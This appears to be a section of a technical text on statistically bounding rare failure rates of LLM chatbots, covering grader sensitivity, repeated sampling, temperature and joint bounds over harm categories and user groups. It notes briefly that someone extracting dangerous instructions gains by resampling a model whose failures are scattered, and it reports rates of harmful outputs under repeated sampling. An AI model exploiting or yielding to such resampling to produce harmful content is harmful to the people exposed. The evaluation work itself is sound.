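as long as h is no larger than n. This is the chance of passing h ordinary tests, so the rule of three applies with h in place of n.

The bound can't be much lower, because the grader might miss every failure. In that case, the flagged answers provide no evidence about the failure rate, and the bound depends only on the h passed answers that people check. If people check 3,000 passed answers and find no failures, the bound is about 0.1%, whether the grader scored 30,000 answers or three billion. To certify a failure rate of one in a million this way, people would have to check three million passed answers, as many as they would need without a grader.

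Unlike a proof in Ray and Thakkar's method, a passing verdict from a language-model grader doesn't rule out a failure. Checking the most suspicious passed outputs first is a good way to find bugs, but it gives no bound on failures among the outputs left unchecked.

People who check the outputs can also miss failures. If they recognise only 80% of the failures they see, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/h to 3/(0.8h), where h is the number of answers they check. For 3,000 answers, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

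### When the sensitivity is known

The bound is much lower if the tester knows that the grader catches at least a share s of all failures. An output is then a flagged failure with probability at least s·p. If people check every flag from n outputs and find no failures, s·p is below about 3/n, so

p < 3/(n·s).

A grader that misses many failures can still certify a low failure rate, as long as the tester knows its sensitivity. With three million outputs and a sensitivity of 90%, the bound is 1.1 in a million. If the grader caught only one failure in ten, the bound would be ten in a million, still a hundred times lower than 3,000 labels on passed outputs can give.

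When failures are rare, a random sample contains too few to measure the grader's sensitivity, the share of failures it flags. The tester can instead collect failures from complaints and earlier versions, or plant wrong answers. Suppose the grader flags all 300 failures in such a collection. If they are a random sample of the failures that occur in use, its sensitivity is at least 98.8% with 97.5% confidence. If the grader also flags none of the three million sampled outputs, the rate of failures it would flag is below 1.23 in a million, again with 97.5% confidence. By the union bound, both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, and dividing the second by the first gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.24 in a million.

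The doubtful assumption is that the collection is a random sample of real failures. Somebody has already noticed the collected failures, so they will tend to be ones that are easy to notice. Planted failures are limited to what their author thought of, and may be more obvious than the chatbot's own mistakes.

Suppose the chatbot openly contradicts the refund policy once in ten million answers, and the grader always catches this. The chatbot also quotes a rule correctly but applies it to the wrong product in 50 answers per million, and the grader never catches that. If the collection contains only open contradictions, the measured sensitivity is 100%, but the true sensitivity is 0.2%. The check of flagged answers and a check of 3,000 passed ones would both find no failures about 64% of the time, even though the chatbot's actual failure rate is 40 times the bound.

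More graders will help only if they miss different failures. Yang and colleagues found that a jury of repeated verdicts adds little when the verdicts' errors are correlated. As with Butler and Finelli's software versions, the tester can't assume that the graders' errors are independent.

The assumption is safest when the tester can prove the sensitivity instead of measuring it. A program that checks quoted refund periods against the database will catch every wrong one if it is correct and finds every period in the text. For this one kind of failure, s is 1 and the bound is 3/n.

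### Using one system's calibration for another

A company can save on expensive human labels by measuring its grader's error rates once and reusing them for every new version of its chatbot, but this works only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Both depend on what the chatbot writes. A grader that is more likely to pass a bad answer when it is long and confident will miss more failures in a version that writes that way.

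Suppose the company's grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on the old chatbot's answers. Like the old chatbot, the new one leaves out a needed step in 10% of answers, but it writes so fluently that the grader catches only 60% of these failures and wrongly flags only 2% of complete answers. The grader therefore flags 7.8% of the new chatbot's answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old sensitivity and specificity estimates a failure rate of 3.3%, and PPI with the old human-minus-grader difference estimates 4.3%. Both make the new chatbot look much better than the old one, though the two fail equally often.

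Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind between real models. Two graders marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On mathematics, the grader Gemma 4 31B had a Youden's J of 0.64 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. On biology, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. The other grader, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 for Gemma 3's biology answers, so it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

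One comparison that used a shared calibration favored the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler shows that any method that shares a calibration between models has this weakness, because it divides the mismatch by J. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared Rogan–Gladen correction was more biased than the raw grader scores. PPI++ remained fairly reliable because it used labels from the model under test. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its uncertainty, before sharing a calibration. But that requires labels from each model, which reduces the saving.

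Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose checking each new system with a small sample of trusted labels. They calibrated a grader on one system's answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and then tested whether the calibrated grader's average error was still zero on four other systems. The calibration passed for three and failed for the fourth, which was designed to be unhelpful. The calibrated scores overstated that system's quality by an average of 0.31. Without calibration, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value in none of 50 runs.

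They report a fourteenfold cost reduction. The figure fits a comparison with having the trusted labeller mark every response from all five systems, not with reaching the same precision from fewer labels, so it need not conflict with the limit on label savings. The trusted labeller was GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't show how well the calibrated scores match human judgement.

A grader's calibration can also fail when the task changes. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied graders that report a probability that an answer is correct. They adjusted these probabilities using labels from one task and applied the adjustment to another, in 1,176 combinations of graders, answer sources and tasks. This did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a simpler adjustment fitted to just 16 labels from the new task.

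They also prove that without labels from the new task or assumptions about it, no procedure can guarantee a good calibration. Two tasks can have identical inputs and grader scores but different correct answers, so no procedure can distinguish them using unlabelled data alone.

A few labels are enough to detect large shifts like these, but not the small shifts that matter at very low failure rates. If the company checks 300 of the answers the grader passed from each new version and finds no failures, it has shown only that less than about 1% of the passed answers are failures.

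## How should prompts and sampled responses be counted?

A language model that samples its words can answer the same prompt well 99 times and badly the hundredth. The tests described so far used a new prompt for every response. Many evaluations instead collect several responses to each prompt, so the total number of responses overstates how much evidence the test provides about new prompts.

Let p(x) be the per-prompt failure probability, the chance that one sampled response to prompt x is a failure. Its average over the input distribution is the failure rate p. The same average can come from very different patterns of failure, so testers also look at the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds some threshold, such as 1%, and at the chance of at least one failure in r independent responses to the same prompt:

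1 − (1 − p(x))^r.

Averaged over prompts, this chance is 1 − E[(1 − p(x))^r]. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses the same formula for the chance of solving a problem at least once in r attempts.

### Equal averages can hide opposite risks

Suppose two chatbots both fail on 0.1% of responses. The first has scattered failures, with p(x) = 0.1% for every prompt. The second has concentrated failures, always failing on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest.

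| | Scattered failures | Concentrated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of prompts with p(x) above 1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a failure in 1,000 responses to one random prompt | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that asking again after a failure also fails | 0.1% | 100% |

A customer who gets a wrong answer from the first chatbot can ask again and will almost certainly get a right one, but asking the second chatbot again won't help. Someone trying to extract dangerous instructions would do better with the first chatbot, because its failures are scattered and any request will work after enough attempts.

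Real models can fail on many prompts that look safe after one response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

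These shares are very sensitive to the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63% of safe prompts would have at least one apparent failure. Olmo-3-7B had the lowest share of the five models, 17.9%, which suggests that the grader raised false alarms less than once in 10,000 harmless responses, at least for that model.

How fast the share grows with r depends on how many prompts have a p(x) close to zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a result about repeated attempts at solving problems, and the same result applies to failures. If the density of p(x) near zero behaves like p^(b−1), the share of prompts without a failure shrinks like r^(−b) for large r. With b = 1/2, sampling a hundred times as many responses reduces that share only tenfold.

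### A million responses without a failure

Suppose the company draws 1,000 customer questions, asks its refund chatbot each one 1,000 times, and finds no failures. It cannot then use the rule of three with n = 1,000,000 to conclude that the failure rate on new questions is below 3 in a million.

The chatbot might fail every time on 0.3% of questions and never on the rest. Its failure rate would then be 3,000 in a million, yet a sample of 1,000 questions would include none of the ones it fails on with probability 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. Sampling more responses to the same 1,000 questions would not lower that probability.

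The guaranteed bound on the average rate is still 0.3%, the same as for one response per question. For a randomly drawn prompt, the chance of r clean responses is E[(1 − p(x))^r]. Since (1 − p(x))^r is never more than 1 − p(x), this chance is at most 1 − p. With n independently drawn prompts, the chance of a completely clean test is therefore at most

(1 − p)ⁿ,

which is the formula behind the exact binomial bound with n prompts. The two sides are equal when every p(x) is either 0 or 1, so no method can give a lower bound without an assumption about how p(x) varies.

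The bound of 3 in a million holds for the 1,000 test questions if the responses are independent. The chance that all the responses are clean is the product of (1 − p(x))^1,000 over these questions. For a given average p̄, this product is largest when every question has the same p(x), so it is at most (1 − p̄)^1,000,000. A company could use this bound if its chatbot offers a fixed menu of these 1,000 questions and customers choose each equally often, but not if customers type their own questions.

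The extra responses also give a much better bound on the share of risky prompts. A prompt with p(x) of at least t produces a failure in r responses with probability at least 1 − (1 − t)^r. After a clean test, the share of such prompts is therefore below about

3 / (n · (1 − (1 − t)^r)).

With one response to each of 1,000 questions, the company can say only that fewer than 30% of questions have a p(x) of 1% or more. With 1,000 responses to each, it can say that fewer than 0.3% do.

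### How much is a repeated response worth?

When a test does contain failures, repeated responses make the estimate of p more precise, but less so than new prompts would. For a given prompt, the average of r responses has mean p(x) and variance p(x)(1 − p(x))/r. Let B be the variance of p(x) between prompts, and W the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), the variance within prompts. The estimate from n prompts with r responses each then has variance

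B/n + W/(nr).

Miller (2024) uses this split in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* to show how far repeated sampling can reduce the variance. Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term. If p(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Going from one response per prompt to two then cuts the variance by a third, going from one to four cuts it by half, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

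The two parts add up to the variance of a single response to a random prompt. B equals E[p(x)²] − p² and W equals p − E[p(x)²], so B + W = p(1 − p). Let ρ be the share of this total that comes from differences between prompts, B/(B + W). Statisticians call ρ the intraclass correlation, and it is also the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. Substituting it into the formula gives

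variance = p(1 − p) · (1 + (r − 1)ρ) / (nr).

This is the variance of a test with nr/(1 + (r − 1)ρ) independent responses, each to a new prompt. That number is the effective sample size. For 1,000 prompts with 1,000 responses each, it is a million if ρ is 0, about 2,000 if ρ is 0.5, and 1,000 if ρ is 1.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured ρ for AI agents that answer questions using web search. They ran each question in GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, 64 times. ρ ranged from 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest level, to 0.774, for GPT-5 on the easiest. At these values, 64 runs of one question give about as much information as 3.2 and 1.3 runs on separate questions, respectively.

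A test with no failures gives no information about ρ, because all the results are the same. The only safe assumption is ρ = 1, which makes the effective sample size the number of prompts.

### Clustered standard errors

Prompts can also depend on each other, for example when several questions refer to the same passage. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such tests. The tester calculates how far each result is from the overall average, adds up these deviations within each group of related prompts, and squares each group's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the total number of results. If results within a group tend to agree, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

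On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, the same loss of precision as keeping only a ninth of the questions. On MGSM, which contains translations of the same mathematics problems, the ratio was 1.9.

Repeated responses to one prompt form a group in the same way. *evalci* (2026), a software library for language-model evaluations, applies the method to these groups. It attributes Miller's threefold increase to repeated sampling, but that increase came from related questions.

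Suppose 1,000 prompts get ten responses each, and two of the prompts fail five times each while the rest never fail. The observed failure rate is 0.1%. The ordinary standard error is 0.032 percentage points and the clustered one is 0.071. Adding 1.645 clustered standard errors gives a nominal 95% upper bound of 0.22%.

That bound is still too low. If 0.43% of prompts failed half the time, the true rate would be about 0.22%, and a test would include two or fewer of these prompts about 20% of the time. Clustering corrects for dependence, but not for the inaccuracy of the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues measured.

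It is also valid to count a prompt as failed if any of its ten responses failed. Two failed prompts in 1,000 give an exact binomial bound of 0.63% on the chance of at least one failure in ten responses. The average failure rate can't be higher than this chance, so the bound applies to it too. Another option is to treat each prompt's share of failed responses as a loss between 0 and 1, and apply the betting method to the 1,000 losses.

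### New prompts or more responses?

For a fixed total number of responses, the variance is lowest when each response is to a different prompt. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which the variance between tasks (B) is five times the variance within a task (W). Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. New prompts are also the right choice for a company that expects no failures and wants the lowest guaranteed bound, because that bound depends only on the number of prompts, n.

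Repeated responses become worthwhile for an estimate when new prompts are expensive. Let C be the cost of a new prompt and c the cost of generating and grading one response. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest at about

r = √((C/c) · (1 − ρ)/ρ).

If an expert charges $10 to write a prompt and each graded response costs $0.10, the best number of responses per prompt is 10 when ρ is 0.5 and about 44 when ρ is 0.05. Grading can be cheaper when responses repeat word for word. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reuses one grade for identical responses to a prompt but still counts each response as a separate draw.

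More responses also help when comparing two models on the same prompts. The same prompts tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation between prompts cancels in the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that most of the remaining variation usually comes from randomness in the responses. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing two models problem by problem and averaging over many responses reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. This doesn't help with a bound on one model's failure rate, because the variation between prompts doesn't cancel there.

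### Responses, conversations, users and days

A failure rate of 0.1% per response is different from 0.1% per conversation, so a certificate has to specify the unit. Suppose every conversation has 20 responses and 0.1% of all responses fail. By the union bound, at most 2% of conversations contain a failure. If responses fail independently, the figure is 1.98%. If all 20 responses fail whenever one does, it is only 0.1%.

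Responses in the same conversation are probably not independent, because the model's earlier answers are part of the input for later ones. One mistake about the refund policy may lead to several more. The same is true of steps in an agent run, where an early error can make every later step wrong.

Converting in the other direction is riskier. If 3,000 sampled conversations of 20 responses each contain no failures, the failure rate per conversation is below 0.1%. Dividing by 20 would give 0.005% per response, but this assumes that responses fail independently. Without that assumption, the bound per response is also 0.1%, as with Lee's windows of events. A test of opening questions alone gives no bound on the twentieth response, which answers a different kind of prompt.

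A user's chance of seeing a failure depends on which prompts she sends and how often. If she sends the same request 1,000 times, the chance is 63% with the chatbot whose failures are scattered and 0.1% with the one whose failures are concentrated. If she sends 1,000 different, independently drawn requests, it is 63% with either chatbot. But users have habits, so their requests are not independent, and a tester who wants a rate per user should sample users and count each one once.

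The expected number of failures per day is the failure rate times the number of daily uses, even if failures depend on each other. But the chance of a day without failures depends on how they cluster. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The average is one harmful output a day, but if the queries are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%, not the 100% their approximation implies. A service that averages 100 failures a day might have about 100 every day, or 36,500 on the day of a faulty update and none for the rest of the year.

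*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) makes conversions of this kind from 100 responses to each of 90 safety prompts. Broadwater notes that shared server conditions can correlate the responses and make the uncertainty look too small. The results also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. If only harmful outputs count, Gemma 3n would produce 5,361 incidents per 100,000 such requests and GPT-OSS-20B would produce 1,262. If inadequate refusals also count, the figures rise to 19,504 and 1,715. If gibberish counts too, GPT-OSS-20B's figure rises to 7,821 and Gemma 3n's stays the same.

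### Temperature and other sampling settings

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely words more often. Testing at temperature zero to get repeatable results changes p(x) and can change the failure rate.

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions with a single word and, at the temperature its users get, has a 10% chance of error on each. At temperature zero it always gives the more likely answer, which is the correct one, so a test of 1,000 questions would find no failures and give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, although users would see a rate of 10%. For this reason, Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. He adds that doing so can turn variation within prompts into variation between them, which sampling more responses per prompt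 can't reduce.

Temperature has had no consistent effect on safety in experiments. In Broadwater's first experiment, Gemma 3n's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. In the second, the failure rates of three of four models changed little between 0 and 0.8, while GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% to 3%. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, so the rate may have fallen because its output became more coherent. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found unsafe rates between 3.0% and 4.1% for an OLMo-3 model at temperatures up to 1.0, and 8.3% at 1.3.

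Other settings limit which words the model can choose. Top-k allows only the k most likely next words, and top-p allows the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to p. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), loosening either limit tended to make attacks succeed more often, but temperature had a larger effect.

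Even at temperature zero, p(x) isn't always exactly 0 or 1. The OLMo-3 model had unsafe rates of 3.9% and 3.0% in two runs at temperature zero, and only 63% of its responses were identical. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with five random seeds. At temperature zero, the judged response changed between refusal, partial help and full compliance for 5–12% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, it changed for 13–24%. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature zero to hardware rounding differences and inconsistent grading.

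The test should therefore use the sampling settings that users will get.

### Finding failures that a short run missed

A developer who wants to find and fix failures, rather than bound their rate, can concentrate repeated responses on the prompts most likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested this on 5,694 safety prompts. They collected five responses to each prompt, then used the prompts' text and these results to train a program to rank the prompts that had not failed. A separate run with 150 responses per prompt then showed which of those prompts could fail.

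| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 responses per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 responses per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 responses | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 responses | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts clean in the short run that failed in the long one | 790 of 4,923 | 214 of 5,610 |
| Share of these in the top-ranked 10% | 25.4% | 18.7% |

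The short run measured the average rate on these prompts well but missed about half of Qwen's failing prompts and most of Gemma's. This is expected when many prompts fail rarely. A prompt with a p(x) of 2% passes all five tests 90% of the time but fails at least once in 150 tests 95% of the time. Qwen's failures were also very unevenly spread across prompts. If every prompt had failed 7.5% of the time, the short run would have found about 1,840 failing prompts and the long run nearly all 5,694.

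The top tenth of the ranking contained about 2.5 times as many hidden failures as random selection would have found for Qwen, and 1.9 times as many for Gemma. A simpler ranking, by similarity to prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well, at 2.4 and 1.7 times. Some of the hidden failures may be grading errors, because one false alarm in 150 responses is enough to mark a prompt as failing. The automated grader agreed with a human on 80% of 200 checked responses.

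In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) apply a similar idea to agents. They replayed 824 recorded runs of 70 airline customer-service tasks, giving each task an impact score from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (an irreversible action). Their method keeps a probability distribution for each task's failure rate. Before each run, it draws a random rate from each distribution, multiplies each rate by the task's impact score, and runs the task with the highest result. With 50 runs, the method reached 86% of the highest possible total of impact-weighted failures, while spreading the runs evenly reached 25%.

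However, this total counts every repeated failure of the same task. Since no failure scores more than 5, the method's average total of 215 means at least 43 of the 50 runs (86%) failed on average. Many of these failures were probably on tasks already known to fail, so a developer looking for new bugs would learn less from the runs than the 86% suggests.

Neither method gives a bound on the failure rate, because the prompts it selects are not a random sample of what users send. Broadwater and Broadwater say that their method is not safety certification. A company can draw prompts at random, compute a bound from one response to each, and then use the ranking to decide where to look for more failures.

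## How can many harm categories and user groups be bounded at once?

Developers usually need to bound more than one failure rate. Leaking a customer's address is worse than misquoting a refund period, and a chatbot that works well in English may do badly in Welsh. A joint guarantee for many harm categories requires surprisingly few extra test cases, and sometimes none. Failure rates for small user groups are harder to bound because each group has few test cases.

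### Why twenty 95% bounds are not jointly reliable

Suppose the company collects a pool of prompts for each of 20 harm categories, such as requests for another customer's data. It draws 1,000 prompts from each pool and finds no failures. By the rule of three, each category's failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

But each of these bounds has its own chance of being false. If every category's true failure rate were just above 0.3%, each category would have a 5% chance of showing no failures, and at least one of the 20 would get a false bound with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

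The Bonferroni correction gives each of K bounds an allowance of δ/K instead of δ, so that by the union bound they all hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. With no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ = δ/K gives a bound of about

ln(K/δ)/n,

the same formula as for choosing among K candidate systems. For 20 categories with 1,000 clean tests each, it is 0.6%, twice the single bound. For 1,000 categories it would be only 0.99%.

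The allowances don't have to be equal. *RubricWorld* (2026), which certifies changes to automated graders, requires only that they add up to δ. The company could assign 2.5% to data leaks and split the rest equally among the other 19 categories. After 1,000 clean tests in each category, the bound would be 0.37% for leaks and 0.66% for each of the others.

Šidák's version is slightly tighter. If the bounds are independent, they all hold with probability (1 − a)ᴷ, where a is the allowance for each, so a can be 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K). For 20 categories this is 0.256% instead of 0.250%, and the bound falls from 0.597% to 0.595%. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, warns that Šidák's version can fail when results are negatively correlated, as when the company marks the same 1,000 responses for two kinds of failure that never occur together. The chance of a false bound can then reach 5.001%, slightly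 above the 5% limit. Šidák's version also improves the bound very little, and Bonferroni works under any dependence.

If the company only wants to claim that categories meet a fixed target, Holm's method can certify more of them. It starts with the Bonferroni test, and each time some categories pass, it divides δ among only those that remain. Suppose the target is 0.5%, and 19 categories have 1,200 clean tests each while the last has 600. Bonferroni requires 1,196 clean tests per category, so it certifies only the 19. Holm's method then tests the last category with the full 5%, which requires only 598 clean tests, so that category passes too.

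The correction matters more as the number of categories grows. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested models that may decline to answer. On a benchmark with 57 subjects, dropping the correction raised the rate of broken guarantees from 0.6% to 14.0%, though the models answered fewer than 2% of questions in that setting. On a benchmark that needed only five bounds, no guarantees were broken with or without the correction.

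### When no correction is needed

If the company only wants to say that every category's failure rate is below some level, it can compute an ordinary 95% bound for each category and apply the highest one to all of them. This statement can be false only if the bound for the category with the highest true rate is false, which happens at most 5% of the time. If each of 20 categories has no failures in 1,000 tests, the company can say that all 20 rates are below 0.3%, half the Bonferroni bound.

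The drawback is that one bad category raises the bound for all the others. If one category had ten failures in 1,000 tests, the company could say only that all 20 rates were below about 1.7%, while Bonferroni would still give an upper bound of 0.6% for each category with no failures. The company also has to choose between the two statements before the test. If it waits for the results and picks whichever looks better, the chance of a false claim can be as high as 10%.

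Statisticians use the same reasoning for pass/fail decisions. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains that a claim made only if every test passes needs no correction, because there is only one opportunity to make it wrongly. *CIVeX* (2026) applies this rule to an AI agent that acts only if the action looks safe under every candidate model of cause and effect. The agent would need a correction if a single favourable model were enough.

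*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) points out that plans requiring every test to pass need more statistical power. If a model fails once in 10,000 responses in each of 20 categories, a test of 1,000 responses in one category will show no failures 90% of the time, but all 20 tests will show no failures only 14% of the time.

If the company grades the same conversations for every category, it can instead bound the total failure rate, counting a conversation as a failure if it fails in any category. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the fact that this total rate lies between the largest category rate and the sum of all the category rates. If 10,000 conversations contain no failure of any kind, the total rate is below 0.030% with 95% confidence, and so is every category's rate. Bonferroni would give a bound of 0.060% for each of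 20 categories. The bound on the total rate also covers unlisted categories, provided the grader would have recognised those failures.

### When some categories have failures

Now suppose that eight of the 10,000 conversations misquote the refund policy and none fails in any other category. The total rate includes those eight failures, so its bound is much weaker for the other 19 categories. The table compares three plans that the company could have adopted before the test.

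| Plan | Every category, if the test is clean | Refund errors, after eight failures | The 19 clean categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the total rate only | 0.030% | 0.144% | 0.144% |
| Bonferroni for 20 categories | 0.060% | 0.197% | 0.060% |
| Half of δ for each method | 0.037% | 0.158% | 0.067% |

Splitting the allowance is a sensible default, because it comes close to the better method whether or not failures appear.

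Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* that correcting only for the categories with no observed failures breaks the guarantee, because the choice of categories then depends on the data. Suppose 20 categories each have a true failure rate of 0.035%, fail independently, and are each tested on 10,000 conversations. In 34% of such tests, exactly one category has no failures. That category then gets the uncorrected upper bound of 0.030%, which is below its true rate.

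Colombi and colleagues instead bound the largest true rate among the "clean" categories, those without an observed failure. When the list of categories is known, they replace K in the Bonferroni formula with an estimate of the number of rare categories, plus an allowance for sampling error. Each category with observed rate q adds (1 − q)^b to the estimate, where b is about ln n, so a clean category adds 1. They also prove that, in general, no valid bound can shrink faster than ln(number of clean categories/δ)/n.

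In their simulations, this refinement gave lower bounds than Bonferroni when most categories were common enough to appear in the sample. It helps little when failures are rare. A category with eight failures in 10,000 conversations still counts as 0.99, and after allowing for sampling error, the bound for the clean categories is about 0.061%, slightly worse than Bonferroni's.

Their result for an unlimited list of categories is more useful here. They prove that no bound chosen before seeing the data can work in that case, but one that uses the sum of the observed category rates can. A simpler argument shows why. Let S be the sum of all the true category rates. At most S/u categories can have a rate of u or more, and each of those stays clean through n tests with probability at most (1 − u)ⁿ. By the union bound, the chance that any of them stays clean is at most

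(S/u) · (1 − u)ⁿ.

Suppose the grader assigns each failed conversation to one main category, under rules set before the test. S is then the total failure rate, and with eight failures it is below 0.158% with 97.5% confidence. Setting the formula equal to the remaining 2.5% of the 5% allowed error gives u = 0.049%. So with 95% confidence, every category without a failure has a rate below 0.049%, however many categories there are. This bound is lower than the 0.060% that Bonferroni gives for 20 categories, because the total is small enough that only a few categories can have rates above 0.049%.

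Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, had earlier solved the case where each test has exactly one outcome, so that the rates add up to 1. In one of his examples, 58 new cancers among young Māori women included only 37 of 75 listed types, but the other 38 could still occur. With 10,000 tests, his upper bound on the rates of unobserved outcomes is about 0.099%, however many outcomes are possible. Bonferroni gives a smaller upper bound unless there are more than about 1,000 possible outcomes.

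### User groups

A user group's failure rate is the share of its own conversations that fail. If a group has 1% of the traffic, a random sample of 100,000 conversations contains about 1,000 from that group. If none of the sampled conversations fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003% overall and 0.3% for the group, a hundred times higher. A failure rate of 0.3% in this group would add only 0.003 percentage points to the overall rate.

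The company can instead test the same number of conversations from every group. The table shows both designs for 30,000 tests and five language groups. Its Bonferroni bounds all hold at once with 95% confidence if no test conversation fails.

| Group's share of traffic | Tests, proportional | Bound | Tests, fixed quota | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18,000 | 0.026% | 6,000 | 0.077% |
| 25% | 7,500 | 0.061% | 6,000 | 0.077% |
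| 10% | 3,000 | 0.15% | 6,000 | 0.077% |
| 4% | 1,200 | 0.38% | 6,000 | 0.077% |
| 1% | 300 | 1.5% | 6,000 | 0.077% |

The quota divides the smallest group's bound by 20 and triples the largest group's. It also raises the bound on the overall rate from 0.010% to 0.030%, because all the failures might be in the largest group, which now gets a third as many tests. Proportional sampling would need 600,000 tests to reach a bound of 0.077% for the smallest group. With the quota, the company still has to collect about 600,000 conversations to find 6,000 from that group, but it has to grade only 30,000.

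An average can hide large differences between groups. In *Certified Domain-Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval*, Manoharan (2026) measured the share of documents a search system returned from the wrong subject area, which ranged from 1% to 63% across four areas. A method that controlled only the average exceeded the limit for the worst area in all 1,000 recalibrations on resampled data.

### A clinical example

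Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, show how much stricter joint guarantees become when groups are small. One of their systems classifies images of skin lesions and recommends what to do next. It makes a serious error if it sends a patient with melanoma or squamous-cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, to routine follow-up. They aimed to certify that it does this in fewer than 5% of such cases.

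The paper checked many decision policies, each overall and by disease, so the 5% allowance for false claims had to cover about 1,350 tests, or about 0.0037% per test. The system made no serious errors on the 42 squamous-cell cases, but with that allowance the exact upper bound on its serious-error rate was 21.6%. The Hoeffding bound was 34.8% and the empirical Bernstein bound was 62.0%.

Li and Yu therefore refused to certify the squamous-cell claim. They certified the melanoma claim, which had 302 cases and a bound of 4.88%, and the claim for both cancers combined. Reporting only the combined result would have hidden the lack of evidence for the rarer cancer.

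Even without the correction, 42 clean cases give a 95% upper bound of 6.9%, which is still above the target. Meeting the target takes 59 clean cases for a single claim and 199 with the full correction.

### Overlapping groups and categories chosen afterwards

A customer can belong to several groups at once, for example by being over 65, writing in Spanish and using a phone. The Bonferroni correction still works because it doesn't assume independence, but the number of groups grows quickly. With ten yes/no features, each of which can be required, excluded or ignored, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups. For the same number of tests, the correction makes each bound only 4.7 times the bound for a single group. The small number of tests in each group is a bigger problem. A group defined by all ten features contains on average one conversation in 1,024, or about 98 in a sample of 100,000. If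 none of those 98 fails, the joint bound for that group is about 13%.

If the whole sample has no failures, the bound on the total failure rate again gives a tighter bound for each group. A group with share w of the traffic contributes w times its own failure rate to the total, which is below 3/n, so the group's rate is below 3/(n·w). For the group with 98 conversations, this is 3.1%. The bound holds for every group at once, including overlapping groups and groups the company defines later, as long as the company knows their true shares of traffic.

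Overlap between harm categories also matters when testers compare them. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) studied conversations that could have several harm labels, and it resampled whole conversations to preserve the overlap. It used 98.33% intervals for three comparisons planned in advance, so that all three held jointly at 95%. Harm in the prompt carried over into the response more often for sexual content than for hate, self-harm or violence. There was too little data to rank the categories by how often a response was more harmful than its prompt.

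Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, use complaints that arrive over time to search for harmed groups among all combinations of features. They test whether a group files a larger share of complaints than its size would predict, correcting for the number of groups. This can reveal problems the developer didn't think to test for, but it gives no upper bound on failures because people may not report the harm they suffer.

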